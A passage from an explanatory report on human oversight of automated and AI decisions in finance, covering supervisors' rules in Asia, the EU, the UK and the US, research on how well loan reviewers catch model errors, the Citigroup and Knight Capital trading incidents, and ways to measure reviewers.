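The bank has two sensible options. It can let the model decide and properly review the cases of applicants who ask, or it can have a well-informed officer make every decision, in which case the safeguards for automated decisions no longer apply. If 3% of 10,000 refused applicants ask for a review and each review takes half an hour, the first option requires 150 hours of work. Reviewing all 10,000 refusals with the same care would take 5,000 hours. Giving an officer one minute per case is the worst choice, because the bank pays for about 170 hours of work and must still provide the safeguards. It may also fail to offer them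 because it believes a person made the decisions.

Having a person review refusals only on request is cheaper, but it leaves out people who do not ask. A bank that does this should make requests easy, for example with a link in the refusal message, and should also check some of the refusals that nobody challenged.

### What supervisors expect in Asia and Europe

The strictest wording on the person's role in supervisors' texts comes from Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), which licenses brokers and fund managers. In November 2024 the SFC sent them a circular on generative AI language models, effective immediately. The SFC treats investment recommendations, advice and research for clients as high-risk uses. For these, it expects a firm to have a human in the loop review the model's output for factual accuracy before passing it on.

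This is human-in-the-loop in the strict sense, because the client receives nothing until the person has checked it. Such a check is hard to reconcile with a chatbot that answers investment questions within seconds. The reviewer's task is fairly narrow, because the SFC's concern is hallucination, in which a language model invents facts. A recommendation can be accurate and still unsuitable for a retired client with few savings, but the firm's ordinary duty to give suitable advice covers that. Ignoring the circular could count against a firm when the SFC considers whether the firm is fit to hold a licence, even though the circular is not a statute.

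Singapore's approach is broader and less specific. The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS) issued its Guidelines on Artificial Intelligence Risk Management on 7 October 2026 for all financial institutions and all forms of AI. According to The Business Times' *MAS rolls out AI risk management guidelines for Singapore's financial sector*, human oversight is one of several controls, including testing and monitoring, that firms should apply in proportion to risk. The board and senior management remain accountable for overseeing AI risks, and firms are responsible for the AI they buy as well as their own.

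Firms have up to two years to prepare. According to Digital Policy Alert, the expectations on governance and risk management systems apply from 7 October 2027, and those on controls over an AI system's life apply from 7 October 2028. Human control is in the second group, according to The Straits Times' *Financial institutions must remain accountable for use of third-party AI tools*. In the first year, a bank therefore needs an inventory of its AI systems and the people accountable for them, and a way to assess the systems' risks. This order is sensible because a bank has to know where it uses AI before it can decide where it needs reviewers.

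MAS expects stricter scrutiny of AI in credit decisions and insurance underwriting, where mistakes or bias could deny people a service. For uses such as proofreading emails and summarising internal meetings, basic policies such as a ban on entering client information are enough. The guidelines also apply to AI agents, but The Business Times reports that MAS will consult the industry in 2027 on what further guidance is needed for agents.

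In the EU, the EBA also raised human oversight in its autumn 2026 risk assessment. Banks told the EBA they expected AI to make staff more productive and improve customer service. The EBA responded that these benefits would depend on sound governance and human oversight, according to Cyprus Mail's *Banks face growing cyber risks as AI and financial links raise concerns* (2026). ABC Color's *La EBA alerta de riesgo de que la IA agrave los ciberataques* (2026) reports that the EBA asked banks to maintain "sufficient" human supervision. Neither article defines "sufficient". A risk assessment states concerns to the industry but does not require banks to appoint a reviewer.

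Under the EBA's 2020 guidelines on loan origination, banks that use automated credit models should understand the models' limitations and have procedures for overriding them and escalating cases. Banks and national supervisors must make every effort to follow EBA guidelines. An EU bank should therefore have someone who can overrule its model long before the AI Act's credit rules take effect.

### American guidance for two kinds of AI

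In the United States, the model risk guidance that the three federal banking agencies issued in April 2026 covers conventional scoring models, including those that use machine learning. It excludes generative AI and agents because, according to the OCC (2026), they are too new and are changing too fast. The OCC also announced that the agencies would ask for comments on banks' use of AI.

The April guidance covers how banks develop, validate, monitor and govern their models, and it is most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The OCC's *Bulletin 2026-13* (2026) also withdrew earlier documents, including the 2011 guidance that many banks had used to build their model controls and a 1997 guide to examining credit scoring models. A bank may keep a person in its lending process for business reasons, but the guidance does not require it to.

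Seven months later the OCC published "Super Intelligence: Supervisory Framework", its framework for generative AI and agents. The US government now uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI in general. Jones Day's *OCC Issues Super Intelligence Supervisory Framework* (2026) describes four illustrative tiers of risk. In the lowest, people control the system and it exposes no customer or financial data. In the highest, the system has significant autonomy and could affect customers or the bank's finances.

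A system's tier depends more on what it is allowed to do than on how advanced it is. A simple agent that follows fixed rules but can start payments may be riskier than a sophisticated model that only drafts internal documents. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues AI Supervisory Framework for Generative and Agentic Systems* lists real-time credit decisions, payment agents, and systems that release payments held for suspected fraud among the uses that examiners may study more closely. The tiers do not set fixed controls, so even a system in the highest tier does not automatically need a person to approve each action.

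For systems with serious consequences, examiners may ask whether the people responsible have enough information, authority and practical ability to intervene. If a reviewer cannot see the customer's documents, for example, an examiner has good reason to ask more questions. According to Steptoe's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework For AI And Autonomous Agents In Banking* (2026), the framework distinguishes a system whose recommendations need meaningful human approval from an agent that acts while staff only watch.

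The framework adds no requirements, and the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it, so any enforcement would rely on older laws. Steptoe points out that an AI system's errors can breach existing duties on fair lending, disclosure and the treatment of borrowers. An examiner could not penalise a bank simply for having no human approver, but could act if its AI agent gave borrowers false information that an approver might have caught.

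### Objectives that firms adopt by choice

A bank that wants more detail than the OCC offers can use the voluntary Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework, which the US Treasury announced in February 2026. Its 230 control objectives describe what a firm's controls should achieve. A firm with a few simple AI tools needs fewer objectives than one that uses AI throughout its business.

The financial framework builds on a general one from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, and has similar objectives for human oversight. NIST recommends that organisations define who oversees each AI system and how people and AI share the work, and that they document and assess their oversight procedures. It also recommends giving someone the responsibility and the means to override or switch off a system that stops working as intended.

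These objectives help a bank organise oversight, but the bank decides whether an officer must approve a particular loan. If the bank promises in a contract with a business partner to meet certain objectives, the partner can enforce that promise even though no regulator would.

### One refused loan under three sets of rules

Suppose a self-employed hairdresser applies online to borrow 12,000 euros, pounds or dollars for a new kitchen. A machine-learning model refuses the loan in four seconds, before any employee has seen the application. The two facts that counted most against the hairdresser were an income that varies from month to month and an unpaid phone bill of 90. The phone company had issued the bill by mistake and later cancelled it, but the credit bureau still lists it.

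In the EU, the lender must tell the hairdresser about the refusal and its use of automated processing. Under the national law implementing the Consumer Credit Directive, the hairdresser can get an explanation, describe what happened with the phone bill and ask for a review of the decision. The lender also needs a legal ground under the GDPR for refusing people automatically. If the bureau's score practically determined the decision, the bureau needs one too. The AI Act does not help the hairdresser in December 2026, and it may not help in 2028 either if the lender keeps the same model.

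A British lender does not have to justify letting a machine make this decision, provided the lender used no sensitive data. It must tell the hairdresser about the decision, consider any response and arrange human intervention if asked. A hairdresser who asks may get much the same result as in the EU. In both places, the refusal stands if the hairdresser does nothing.

An American lender generally has 30 days after receiving a completed application to send its decision. Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, entitles the hairdresser to the specific reasons for the refusal, and the lender can't just say that the application fell short of the required score. If the lender relied on a credit report, the Fair Credit Reporting Act entitles the hairdresser to the bureau's name, any credit score the lender used and a free copy of the report. The hairdresser can dispute the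 phone bill with the bureau, which normally has 30 days to investigate. Neither law requires anyone at the bank to reconsider the application. The hairdresser can apply again once the bureau has corrected the report, but the same model may well assess the new application.

The American rules deal reasonably well with the phone bill error. The lender's reasons point to it, and correcting the bureau's record helps with every other lender. People in the EU and the UK can also have wrong data corrected. The irregular income is recorded correctly, so there is nothing to dispute, and a person would have to look at several years of accounts to see that the hairdresser earns plenty over a full year. EU and UK law provide a way to ask for that judgement, though evidence is needed to show whether reviewers exercise it well. In the United States, whether a person reviews the case depends on the lender's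 own policy.

If an officer confirmed the refusal after looking at the model's summary for 20 seconds, very little would change. In the EU, the right to a review under the directive would still apply, and the decision may still count as solely automated under the GDPR. In the UK, the officer's involvement would probably not be meaningful, so the safeguards would remain. The American lender would still have to give the same reasons.

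If the officer had instead spent half an hour studying the accounts and then refused the loan, the British safeguards for automated decisions would no longer apply. A borrower in the EU could still ask for a review, because the assessment involved automated processing. The American borrower would again receive reasons but no review.

### The main texts compared

| Text | Status | What the person must do |
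|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Binding law; applies to credit scoring and to life and health insurance pricing from 2 December 2027, with relief for older systems | Understand and monitor the system, and be able to override or stop it; no duty to approve each decision |
| GDPR, Article 22, with the SCHUFA ruling | Binding law since May 2018; ruling of December 2023 | Intervene when a customer contests an automated decision made under a contract or by consent |
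| EU Consumer Credit Directive | Binding through national laws; rules due to apply from 20 November 2026 | Explain the assessment and review the decision at the consumer's request |
| UK Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 | Binding law; provisions in effect since February 2026 | Take a meaningful part in the decision, or intervene afterwards if the customer asks |
| US Regulation B and Fair Credit Reporting Act | Binding law | No review required; the lender must give specific reasons for a refusal |
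| Hong Kong SFC circular | Supervisory expectation since November 2024 | Check the facts in AI-generated investment advice, recommendations and research before the client receives them |
| Singapore MAS guidelines | Supervisory guidelines; human control expected from 7 October 2028 | Oversee AI in proportion to its risk, with stricter control of credit and underwriting |
| EBA autumn 2026 risk assessment | Supervisory statement; no new duty | Provide "sufficient" supervision, which the EBA leaves to banks to work out |
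| US model risk guidance | Non-binding guidance of April 2026; excludes generative AI and agents | No approval of individual decisions required |
| OCC framework | Resource for examiners, November 2026; no new requirements | Have the information, authority and practical ability to intervene in high-consequence uses |
| US Financial Services AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary, February 2026 | Fill a defined oversight role, with the means to override or switch off the system |

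## Do human reviewers catch the system's errors?

Human reviewers catch some of an AI system's errors, but they miss many others and sometimes replace a correct answer with a wrong one. They tend to do best when they have relevant information that the system lacks, and when their employer gives them time to check its answers and a good reason to do so.

### Lending with discriminatory advice

In 2023 the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's scientific service, tested whether professionals would correct an AI system that discriminates. In the experiment, 1,411 banking and human resources professionals in Italy and Germany chose between applicants for loans or jobs (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2024, *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*).

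The researchers needed applicants whose behaviour they already knew, so they had 528 members of the public play a simple lending game. Each player borrowed 100 tokens, turned them into 300 through an investment and decided how many to send back. The players also added up numbers against the clock, as a proxy for performance at work. The researchers used the results to train two versions of an AI system for each task. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and, less strongly, Germans, while the "fair" version left out both characteristics.

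Each professional then picked one applicant from each of 12 pairs, knowing that their pay depended on how a chosen applicant had performed. About a third worked without AI, a third with the fair version and a third with the generic one. The researchers told people using the generic version that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

Despite this warning, the professionals followed the generic AI as readily as the fair one. Those working alone tended to favour women. This preference disappeared with the fair AI and turned into discrimination against women with the generic AI. The generic AI also led people to discriminate against Italians, and the fair AI did not remove nationality bias.

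The professionals often went against the AI's advice, however. Even when it rated one applicant two grades higher than the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following either AI, but people with AI earned no more than people without it. Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion, the tendency to discount a machine's advice even when it is better than one's own judgement. Although the reviewers lost most of the benefit of the AI's accuracy, they still picked up some of its bias.

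Real loan officers have more at stake than the few euros on offer in this study, and they see more than six facts about each applicant. But they may also find discrimination harder to spot. The generic AI listed gender among its reasons, whereas a commercial model might discriminate through something less obvious, such as an applicant's occupation. In follow-up interviews and workshops, participants asked for better guidance on when to override the AI and complained that they had no feedback on whether decisions turned out well. When their employer's interests conflicted with their own idea of fairness, they put the employer first.

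### Forecasting which borrowers will default

In *The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*, Green and Chen (2019) measured how much accuracy is lost when a person has the final say. They recruited 732 Americans online and asked each participant to estimate how likely each of 40 borrowers was to default. The loans were real and dated from 2015, so the researchers knew which borrowers had repaid. They also trained a model on loans from the same lender and showed its forecasts to most participants.

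Each forecast scored 1 − (*p* − *y*)², where *p* is the forecast chance of default and *y* is 1 if the borrower defaulted and 0 if not. A forecast of 20% scores 0.96 if the borrower repays and 0.36 if they default. People without the model averaged 0.757, people who saw its forecasts averaged 0.802, and the model alone averaged 0.823. Seeing the forecasts closed about two thirds of the gap between people and the model, but participants would have scored higher by copying them.

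Scores also depended on how people used the model. Those who had to write down their own forecast before seeing the model's averaged 0.813, while those who learned after each case whether the borrower had defaulted averaged only 0.779, because many began forecasting 0% or 100%.

Participants' confidence did not predict their accuracy, and they could not tell how accurate the model was. This is a serious problem for human review, because reviewers have to know roughly when the model is wrong to choose which answers to change. But the participants were not loan officers, and they saw only the seven facts that the model had already used, so they could add only a different opinion about the same information.

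### Reviewers with something to add

Loan officers at a Chinese lender contributed something the AI did not. The company let AI make all its small-business loan decisions from 2021 to mid-2023, then brought people back. The AI now recommends whether to lend, how much and on what terms. A randomly assigned officer talks to the applicant online for about half an hour, then decides. Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The Value of Man in AI + Man*, studied 18,490 loans that 24 officers approved in 2024.

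The loans earned an average profit of 13,153 yuan, compared with an estimated 12,109 if the company had followed the AI. The officers added more profit when their notes contained information the AI lacked, such as that a borrower's daughters were willing to support the business or that a lawsuit would soon be over. But the officers' changes reduced the profit on about 43% of the loans. Officers did worse with applicants who also owed money to other lenders, complicated cases where the AI's ability to process large amounts of data is most useful.

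These figures depend on an estimate of what would have happened without the officers. Chen and colleagues assume that borrowers would have defaulted just as often on the AI's terms, although the officers lent larger sums at lower interest rates. For the loans that the AI had recommended refusing, about 61% of the sample, they assume that the money would have gone to other borrowers. Profit is also an incomplete measure of a good decision, because a loan that the borrower cannot afford may still be profitable if the lender's debt collectors put pressure on the borrower's relatives.

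*The Power of Disagreement* (Wang, Zhang and Lu, 2025) reports a field experiment in which some loan evaluators could see the main factors behind an algorithm's recommendation and others could not. According to an interview with Lu in Arizona State University's *Keeping tabs on the algorithm* (2026), seeing the factors made evaluators' disagreements with the algorithm more accurate but not much more frequent. Those who saw the factors turned away fewer good borrowers without approving significantly more bad ones. The gains came from a small number of cases in which the algorithm's reasons seemed to contradict each other, and evaluators who disagreed too often made decisions worse.

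Explanations seem to help most when reviewers have other facts to compare them with. In *1 + 1 > 2?*, Lu and Zhang found that evaluators at a large Asian microloan company made significantly better decisions when they had both explanations and a large amount of information about the applicant. Green and Chen's participants, who had only the seven facts the model used, became no more accurate when they saw explanations.

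*My Advisor, Her AI and Me* (Yang, Bauer and colleagues, 2025) reports a different result for financial advice at a large German savings bank, which was considering offering its customers investments in personal loans. An AI system produced the advice, and bankers could change it before it went to customers. Their changes affected the kind of advice given but left its average quality about the same. Customers were still more likely to follow advice that a banker had approved, especially on riskier investments, and they earned more as a result.

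A further online experiment suggested that customers followed the banker mainly because a human adviser made them feel more comfortable, with no sign that they thought the advice was better. Following the advice worked out well because it was good, but if the AI had made a mistake that the banker missed, following it would have cost customers money.

### Why reviewers miss mistakes

Automation bias can affect conscientious people. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes 1999 research by Skitka and colleagues on flying with automated aids. People followed recommendations they would not have made themselves and cross-checked less when the automation was present. Checking takes effort, and if the machine is usually right, skipping the check usually has no bad consequences.

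A better AI system can make its reviewers worse at catching errors. Dell'Acqua (2022), in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, used a formal model to argue that people have less reason to pay attention as the AI improves, and tested the argument on 181 professional recruiters who reviewed 44 résumés. According to Yang and colleagues' summary, recruiters who trusted a high-performing AI too much made poorer choices. Suppose a system gets 5% of cases wrong and its reviewers catch 80% of the errors, so 1% of all cases end up wrong. If an upgrade cuts the system's error rate to 2% but its reviewers relax and catch only 40% of the errors, 1.2% of all cases end up wrong.

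Rare errors are also harder to spot. A fraud analyst who reviews 100 alerts a day will see five mistakes a day if the system is wrong once in 20 cases, but only about one a month if it is wrong once in 2,000. With so few examples, the analyst may forget what a mistake looks like.

Reviewers add less when they are tired or hurried. At the Chinese lender, the officers' average contribution was worth 0.21% of the amount lent. It was lower by 0.23% during the busiest hours, enough to cancel the average gain, and it also fell around national holidays. The study used busy hours and holidays as signs of mental fatigue, which it did not measure directly.

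Some reviewers lack the information they need. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2023) found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* that showing radiologists an AI system's predictions did not improve their performance on average, but giving them contextual information did. A bank might improve its loan reviewers' decisions more by letting them phone applicants than by redesigning the screen that displays the score.

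However, more discretion leaves more room for prejudice. Some lenders might ask a person to decide whenever a model is unsure, hoping the person will correct any bias. *Unequal Uncertainty* (2025) points out that the person may instead refuse applicants the model would have accepted. If this happens more often to minority applicants, human review makes discrimination worse.

Reviewers often have an incentive to agree with the system. An officer who rejects the AI's advice and is wrong must defend the decision personally, whereas one who follows bad advice can blame the system. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) therefore recommends that overriding a system should not harm a reviewer's career, and that training should include cases where the system is known to be wrong.

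The Chinese lender's experience shows how hard it is to get incentives right. It displayed officers' progress on a large screen in a meeting room, and those who fell behind their colleagues in approvals made less profitable decisions. In July 2024 the company began to give the default rate of an officer's loans as much weight as the number approved. Officers then made better use of what they learned about borrowers' prospects and families, and favouritism towards people from their home town did less damage. But fatigue and peer pressure affected officers more, and they discounted the AI's advice more.

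### Citigroup and the 711 warnings

In May 2022 an employee at Citigroup's London trading business dismissed hundreds of warnings and accidentally started selling billions of dollars' worth of shares. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which oversees British financial markets, investigated, as did the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the part of the Bank of England that supervises the soundness of banks and large investment firms. No AI made the original mistake, but people who review AI output may well receive warnings in the same way.

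According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the trader meant to sell a basket of European shares worth $58 million. The order screen had one box for the basket's value and another for the number of units of a share index, and the trader typed 58 million into the units box. Each unit was worth about $7,684, so the system created a basket worth $444 billion.

The trader then checked a field that should have shown the basket's value. Because a data feed was down, the system used a price of −1 and displayed −58,000,000, which looked like the expected figure. Other fields showed the correct value, but the trader did not check them.

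At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, but only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority's *Final Notice* (2024) states that 65 of them concerned hard blocks, which a trader cannot override. The rest were soft blocks, and the trader dismissed them all with one click. The warning about the basket's total size was at the bottom of the list and, because of the missing data, gave no amount. A second pop-up showed that the remaining orders were worth about $196 billion, and the trader clicked "OK".

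The table shows what happened to the basket.

| Stage | Number of orders | Value |
|---|---|---|
| The trader creates the basket | 349 | $444bn |
| Hard blocks stop orders before they reach the trading system | 58 | $248bn |
| The trading system rejects orders on arrival | 7 | $7bn |
| Automatic controls suspend orders during trading | 242 | $163bn |
| Orders remain free to trade until the trader cancels | 42 | $24.6bn |
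| Shares sold before the cancellation | Parts of 283 | $1.4bn |

Automatic controls stopped about 94% of the basket by value, while the warnings that relied on the trader's judgement stopped none of it. An automatic limit on the size of a whole basket would have prevented the incident. Citigroup had had such a limit in New York since 2013 but had not introduced it in London.

The people who were supposed to watch the trading did not catch the mistake either. The usual monitoring team was on leave, and the colleagues covering for it did not act on 284 alerts about large orders. They telephoned other trading desks and read the news to find out why European markets were falling. A separate team's software had filtered out most of the alerts, and that team sent its first email about the problem 20 minutes after the trading had stopped. The trader found the mistake at 09:07 while checking the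 desk's overall position, and cancelled the orders just after 09:10. By then a major European share index had fallen just over 4%, and Citigroup lost $48 million.

The firm had reason to know that its warnings were weak. In August 2020, its internal auditors reported that nobody was monitoring whether traders had good reasons to override soft blocks. That November, a trader on the same desk closed a pop-up that would have revealed a different problem, and explained that such pop-ups appeared often. People learn to dismiss warnings that usually don't signal a real problem, so adding more warnings may make each one less effective.

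The FCA fined Citigroup about £27.8 million and the PRA fined it about £33.9 million. Both figures include a 30% discount for settling.

### Who gets the blame

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, coined the term "moral crumple zone" for a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the human operator of an automated system can similarly shield the technology and the company behind it, because investigators and the public look first at the person who was nearest when the system failed.

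Ben Green, who worked on the loan-default experiment, has more broadly criticized rules that require human oversight of government algorithms. Green argues that people mostly cannot do what these rules expect of them, so the rules make flawed systems seem acceptable and let agencies and vendors avoid responsibility for them. Green would instead require an institution to justify its use of an algorithm and to provide evidence that any planned human oversight works before relying on that oversight.

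The criticism applies easily to banks. Suppose a lender buys a poor scoring model and gives an officer four minutes to confirm each refusal, without access to the applicant's bank statements. When an applicant complains, the lender can say that an experienced officer reviewed the decision. If a regulator later finds discrimination, the lender can retrain the officer and keep the model.

Defenders of human review reply that some cases need a person. HIIG, a Berlin institute that studies the internet and society, concluded from a case study of credit lending that human judgement is indispensable, particularly in ambiguous cases. The Chinese officers' results partly support this, since the officers gained most from facts the AI did not have. Removing the officer would not improve a bad model, and it would leave applicants unable to explain an unusual income to anyone.

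Others accept that individual reviewers are not enough but would rather improve the process they work within. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring AI-assisted decisions for bias and giving reviewers clear rules for overriding the AI. Lu argues that accountability rests with the whole decision-making system, including who has authority and when they may overrule the algorithm.

Regulators sometimes hold the firm responsible for an employee's mistake. Both British regulators recognised that the Citigroup trader had made a mistake, but they fined the firm for lacking the controls that should have stopped it.

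Green's argument is strongest where the reviewer sees only what the model saw. Such a reviewer is unlikely to improve on the model's decisions and may well make them worse, so the firm should have to show that the review is useful. The argument is weaker where an officer can speak to the applicant and change the result. Even then, the Chinese officers reduced profits on two loans in five, so a firm needs to measure whether its own reviewers improve decisions.

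### How to measure a reviewer

The override rate is the share of the system's recommendations that reviewers change. It is easy to collect but as hard to interpret as the approval rate for the invoice agent's payments. For example, two lenders might each review 10,000 recommendations a month and override 1% of them.

| | Good model, careful reviewers | Poor model, rubber-stamping |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations reviewed | 10,000 | 10,000 |
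| Wrong recommendations | 110 | 800 |
| Overrides | 100 | 100 |
| Overrides that correct a mistake | 90 | 40 |
| Overrides that spoil a correct answer | 10 | 60 |
| Share of mistakes caught | 82% | 5% |
| Wrong decisions after review | 30 | 820 |

At the first lender, reviewers cut the number of wrong decisions from 110 to 30. At the second, reviewers accept almost all of the system's decisions, and their few overrides leave the lender with 20 more wrong decisions than it would have had without reviewers.

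The rate at which people agree with AI has the same weakness as the override rate. *Fairness Explanations Improve Fairness In Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), an experiment on parole decisions, uses the agreement rate to measure automation bias, but a good reviewer should agree with correct recommendations. A better measure would be how often people agree with wrong recommendations.

Setting a target for overrides would also be a mistake, because staff could meet it by changing sound decisions. The SCHUFA ruling makes such a target more tempting for lenders in the EU, because it gives them a reason to show that their employees sometimes depart from a credit score.

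Seeded errors are a more direct test. The firm secretly adds cases with known mistakes to the reviewers' queue and counts how many they catch. Airports test baggage screeners in a similar way, using software that inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans. The firm must make sure that a seeded case cannot take effect if a reviewer approves it, and the mistakes should resemble the system's real ones. An income with an extra zero is much easier to spot than one taken from the wrong year.

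Suppose reviewers catch 30 of 50 seeded errors, or 60%. If they also caught 90 genuine errors that month, the system probably made about 150, and about 60 got through. This estimate is rough, because with only 50 seeded errors the true catch rate could easily be anywhere from 46% to 72%. Seeding also helps keep reviewers alert by giving them more errors to find.

In a blind second review, another employee decides a sample of the same cases without seeing the system's recommendation or the first reviewer's decision. If the two employees disagree, a senior colleague settles the case. For example, a bank might repeat 300 reviews and find that nine of the original decisions were wrong, which suggests an error rate of about 3%. This method finds mistakes that nobody thought to seed, but it costs as much per case as the original review, and two employees with the same training may miss the same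 mistakes.

Lenders often learn whether a decision was right only months later, and only for the loans they made. If an officer wrongly refuses a good borrower, there will be no repayment record to show the mistake. Blind second reviews should therefore include plenty of refusals.

A firm can also ask reviewers to record their own estimate before they see the model's, as Green and Chen did. They calculated the model's influence as the change in the reviewer's estimate divided by the initial gap between the reviewer's estimate and the model's. If a reviewer first puts the chance of default at 20%, the model says 60% and the reviewer settles on 50%, the influence is 30 ÷ 40, or 0.75. The model's influence on a good reviewer should be high when the model is right and low when it is wrong.

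Results may differ widely between reviewers. *Man and machine* (2026), a review of research on algorithms in courts, cites a study in which some judges outperformed the algorithm's recommendations. A bank could give its hardest cases to loan officers who outperform its system, but it would need to test each officer on many seeded cases to tell skill from luck.

Human review costs money, as do these tests. In The Business Times' *Human oversight in AI should be measured, not assumed*, Wei You Pan, a technology executive at the database company MongoDB, cites a McKinsey finding that human oversight made up 70% to 75% of the variable running costs of a bank's customer service AI agent. Pan suggests that banks collect evidence on where reviewers catch serious problems and where they only cause delay, but accepts that some checks may be necessary for accountability even if reviewers rarely intervene.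 If a bank finds that its reviewers catch only one error in 20, it should first check whether they have the time and documents to do better.

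## What can people control when decisions take seconds or less?

When an AI system decides in seconds or less, people can rarely approve each decision, but they can still set limits beforehand, watch the running totals, stop the system and repair the damage. Individual approval fails when the system produces more cases than the staff can read, or when latency, the delay between a request and its answer, has to be shorter than the time a person needs to think. A bank can ease the volume problem by hiring more reviewers. Hiring does not solve the latency problem, because a card payment that needs an answer in one second cannot wait even for an idle reviewer.

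### More alerts than reviewers

Suppose a bank's fraud software raises 20,000 alerts a day and a reviewer needs four minutes for each. Reviewing them all takes about 1,333 hours. If each reviewer spends six hours a day on alerts, the bank needs about 222 reviewers every day. Fraud continues at weekends, so if each reviewer works five days a week, the bank needs about 311 in total, before allowing for holidays and illness.

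A large bank could easily have 20,000 alerts a day. The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards AI monitoring AI* reports that the bank whose agent writes fraud rules monitors more than 80 million signals a day across its payments and digital channels. One alert for every 4,000 signals would produce that many.

A bank with only 60 reviewers could give each alert about 65 seconds, or review the 5,400 most worrying alerts properly and let software settle the rest. The second is usually better if the software ranks alerts well, though the bank should also check a sample of the alerts that nobody reviewed.

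Alerts also arrive unevenly, so a surge in volume can delay decisions. All 222 reviewers working at once could clear about 3,330 alerts an hour. If criminals test a batch of stolen cards and 6,000 alerts arrive within an hour, the last customers in the queue wait most of another hour for an answer.

### When the answer is due in seconds

Shoppers at a till expect a card payment to go through within a second or two. The bank's fraud model gets only part of that time, because the request also has to travel from the shop through the card network and back. The model therefore accepts or declines the payment without human review. If it declines, many banks text the cardholder to ask whether the purchase was genuine, and the cardholder can confirm and try again. The cardholder is well placed to do this check because they know whether they tried to make the purchase.

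The EU's Instant Payments Regulation of 2024 requires instant payments in euros to reach the recipient's account within ten seconds, at any hour of any day. Banks in the euro area have had to offer this service since October 2025. The ten seconds must cover the work of both banks and the payment system between them. The sender's bank can refuse a payment that looks fraudulent, but its staff have no time to review it first, since a four-minute review would take 24 times the limit for the whole payment.

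The regulation deals with this partly by moving checks outside the ten seconds allowed for a payment. Before the customer authorises a payment, the bank must check whether the recipient's name matches the account number and warn the customer if it does not. The ten seconds have not started at that point, so the customer has time to telephone the recipient. For EU sanctions, banks screen their own customers at least once a day instead of checking the names on each instant payment. Customers can also ask their bank to set a maximum amount for their instant payments.

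These checks do not stop every fraud. A customer who believes a fraudster may ignore the warning, and ten seconds later the money is in an account that the fraudster can empty. The bank's staff can then only ask the receiving bank to freeze whatever is left.

### What a slow stop costs

In trading, a faulty system can repeat its mistake thousands of times before anyone notices. A simple formula gives the cost:

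loss before a stop = loss rate × (time to detect + time to decide + time to act)

The loss rate is the money the fault costs per minute. Detecting means noticing that something is wrong, deciding means choosing to stop the system, and acting means carrying out the stop. The three times add up, so an excellent alarm saves little if staff spend half an hour discussing what it means.

The case of Knight Capital, a New Jersey broker that accounted for about a tenth of trading in US-listed shares, shows how the times add up. Its system did not use AI. The facts come from *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), an order by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets. Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

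Knight used an automatic router to split each customer's order into smaller ones and send them to the exchanges. The router still contained Power Peg, an old function that Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to stop sending small orders when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the software and did not test whether Power Peg still worked.

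In July 2012 Knight installed new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme that was due to start on 1 August. The new code was meant to replace Power Peg, and it reused the flag (a yes-or-no setting) that had once switched Power Peg on. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the router's eight servers. Knight had no rule requiring a second technician to check the work.

From about 8:01 a.m. on 1 August, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the router and the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and nobody acted on them in the hour and a half before the market opened. An employee who read and understood one of them could have prevented the whole loss.

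When trading began, the eighth server started filling orders without stopping. The router turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks in about 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 trades a second. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of unwanted shares and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. It lost more than $460 million.

Senior employees saw a large position building up in one account almost as soon as the market opened, so most of the 45 minutes went on deciding and acting. The account held trades from several sources, so staff could not quickly tell where the position came from. The monitoring screen did not show the limits for each account, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. Knight had no written procedure for disconnecting a faulty system, and its technicians looked for the cause while the router kept trading. They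 removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, which then began to run Power Peg too.

Over 45 minutes, $460 million is about $10.2 million a minute. The table applies that rate to faster stops.

| How the stop works | Time | Loss at a constant rate |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | 45 minutes | $460 million |
| A person stops the router | 5 minutes | $51 million |
| An alert after 5 seconds, 2 minutes to decide, 30 seconds to act | 155 seconds | $26 million |
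| Software stops the router | 5 seconds | $0.85 million |

The constant rate of loss is an assumption. Knight's loss depended on the cost of unwinding its shares, and a large position usually costs more per share to unwind than a small one. If the loss grew with the square of the time, stopping after five minutes would have limited it to only about $6 million. Even then, the automatic stop would have kept the loss far smaller.

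Knight had a $2 million limit on the account where the positions appeared, but had not connected it to anything that could block orders. At that morning's average pace, the router would have passed $2 million in about a second.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

An automatic stop can also work when nobody knows what is wrong. During the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and recovered within minutes. A fund manager was using an algorithm to sell many E-Minis, futures contracts that track the S&P 500 share index. According to WatersTechnology's *Sell Algo Fuels May 6 Flash Crash*, the algorithm aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price.

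This rule worked badly in a nervous market. High-frequency traders, firms whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought the first contracts and then sold them aggressively. Their selling raised the trading volume, so the algorithm sold faster. If volume rises from 50,000 to 150,000 contracts a minute, a 9% rule raises sales from 4,500 to 13,500, even if the extra volume is only computers trading the same contracts back and forth. For about a minute and a half, much of the trading was this kind of back-and-forth.

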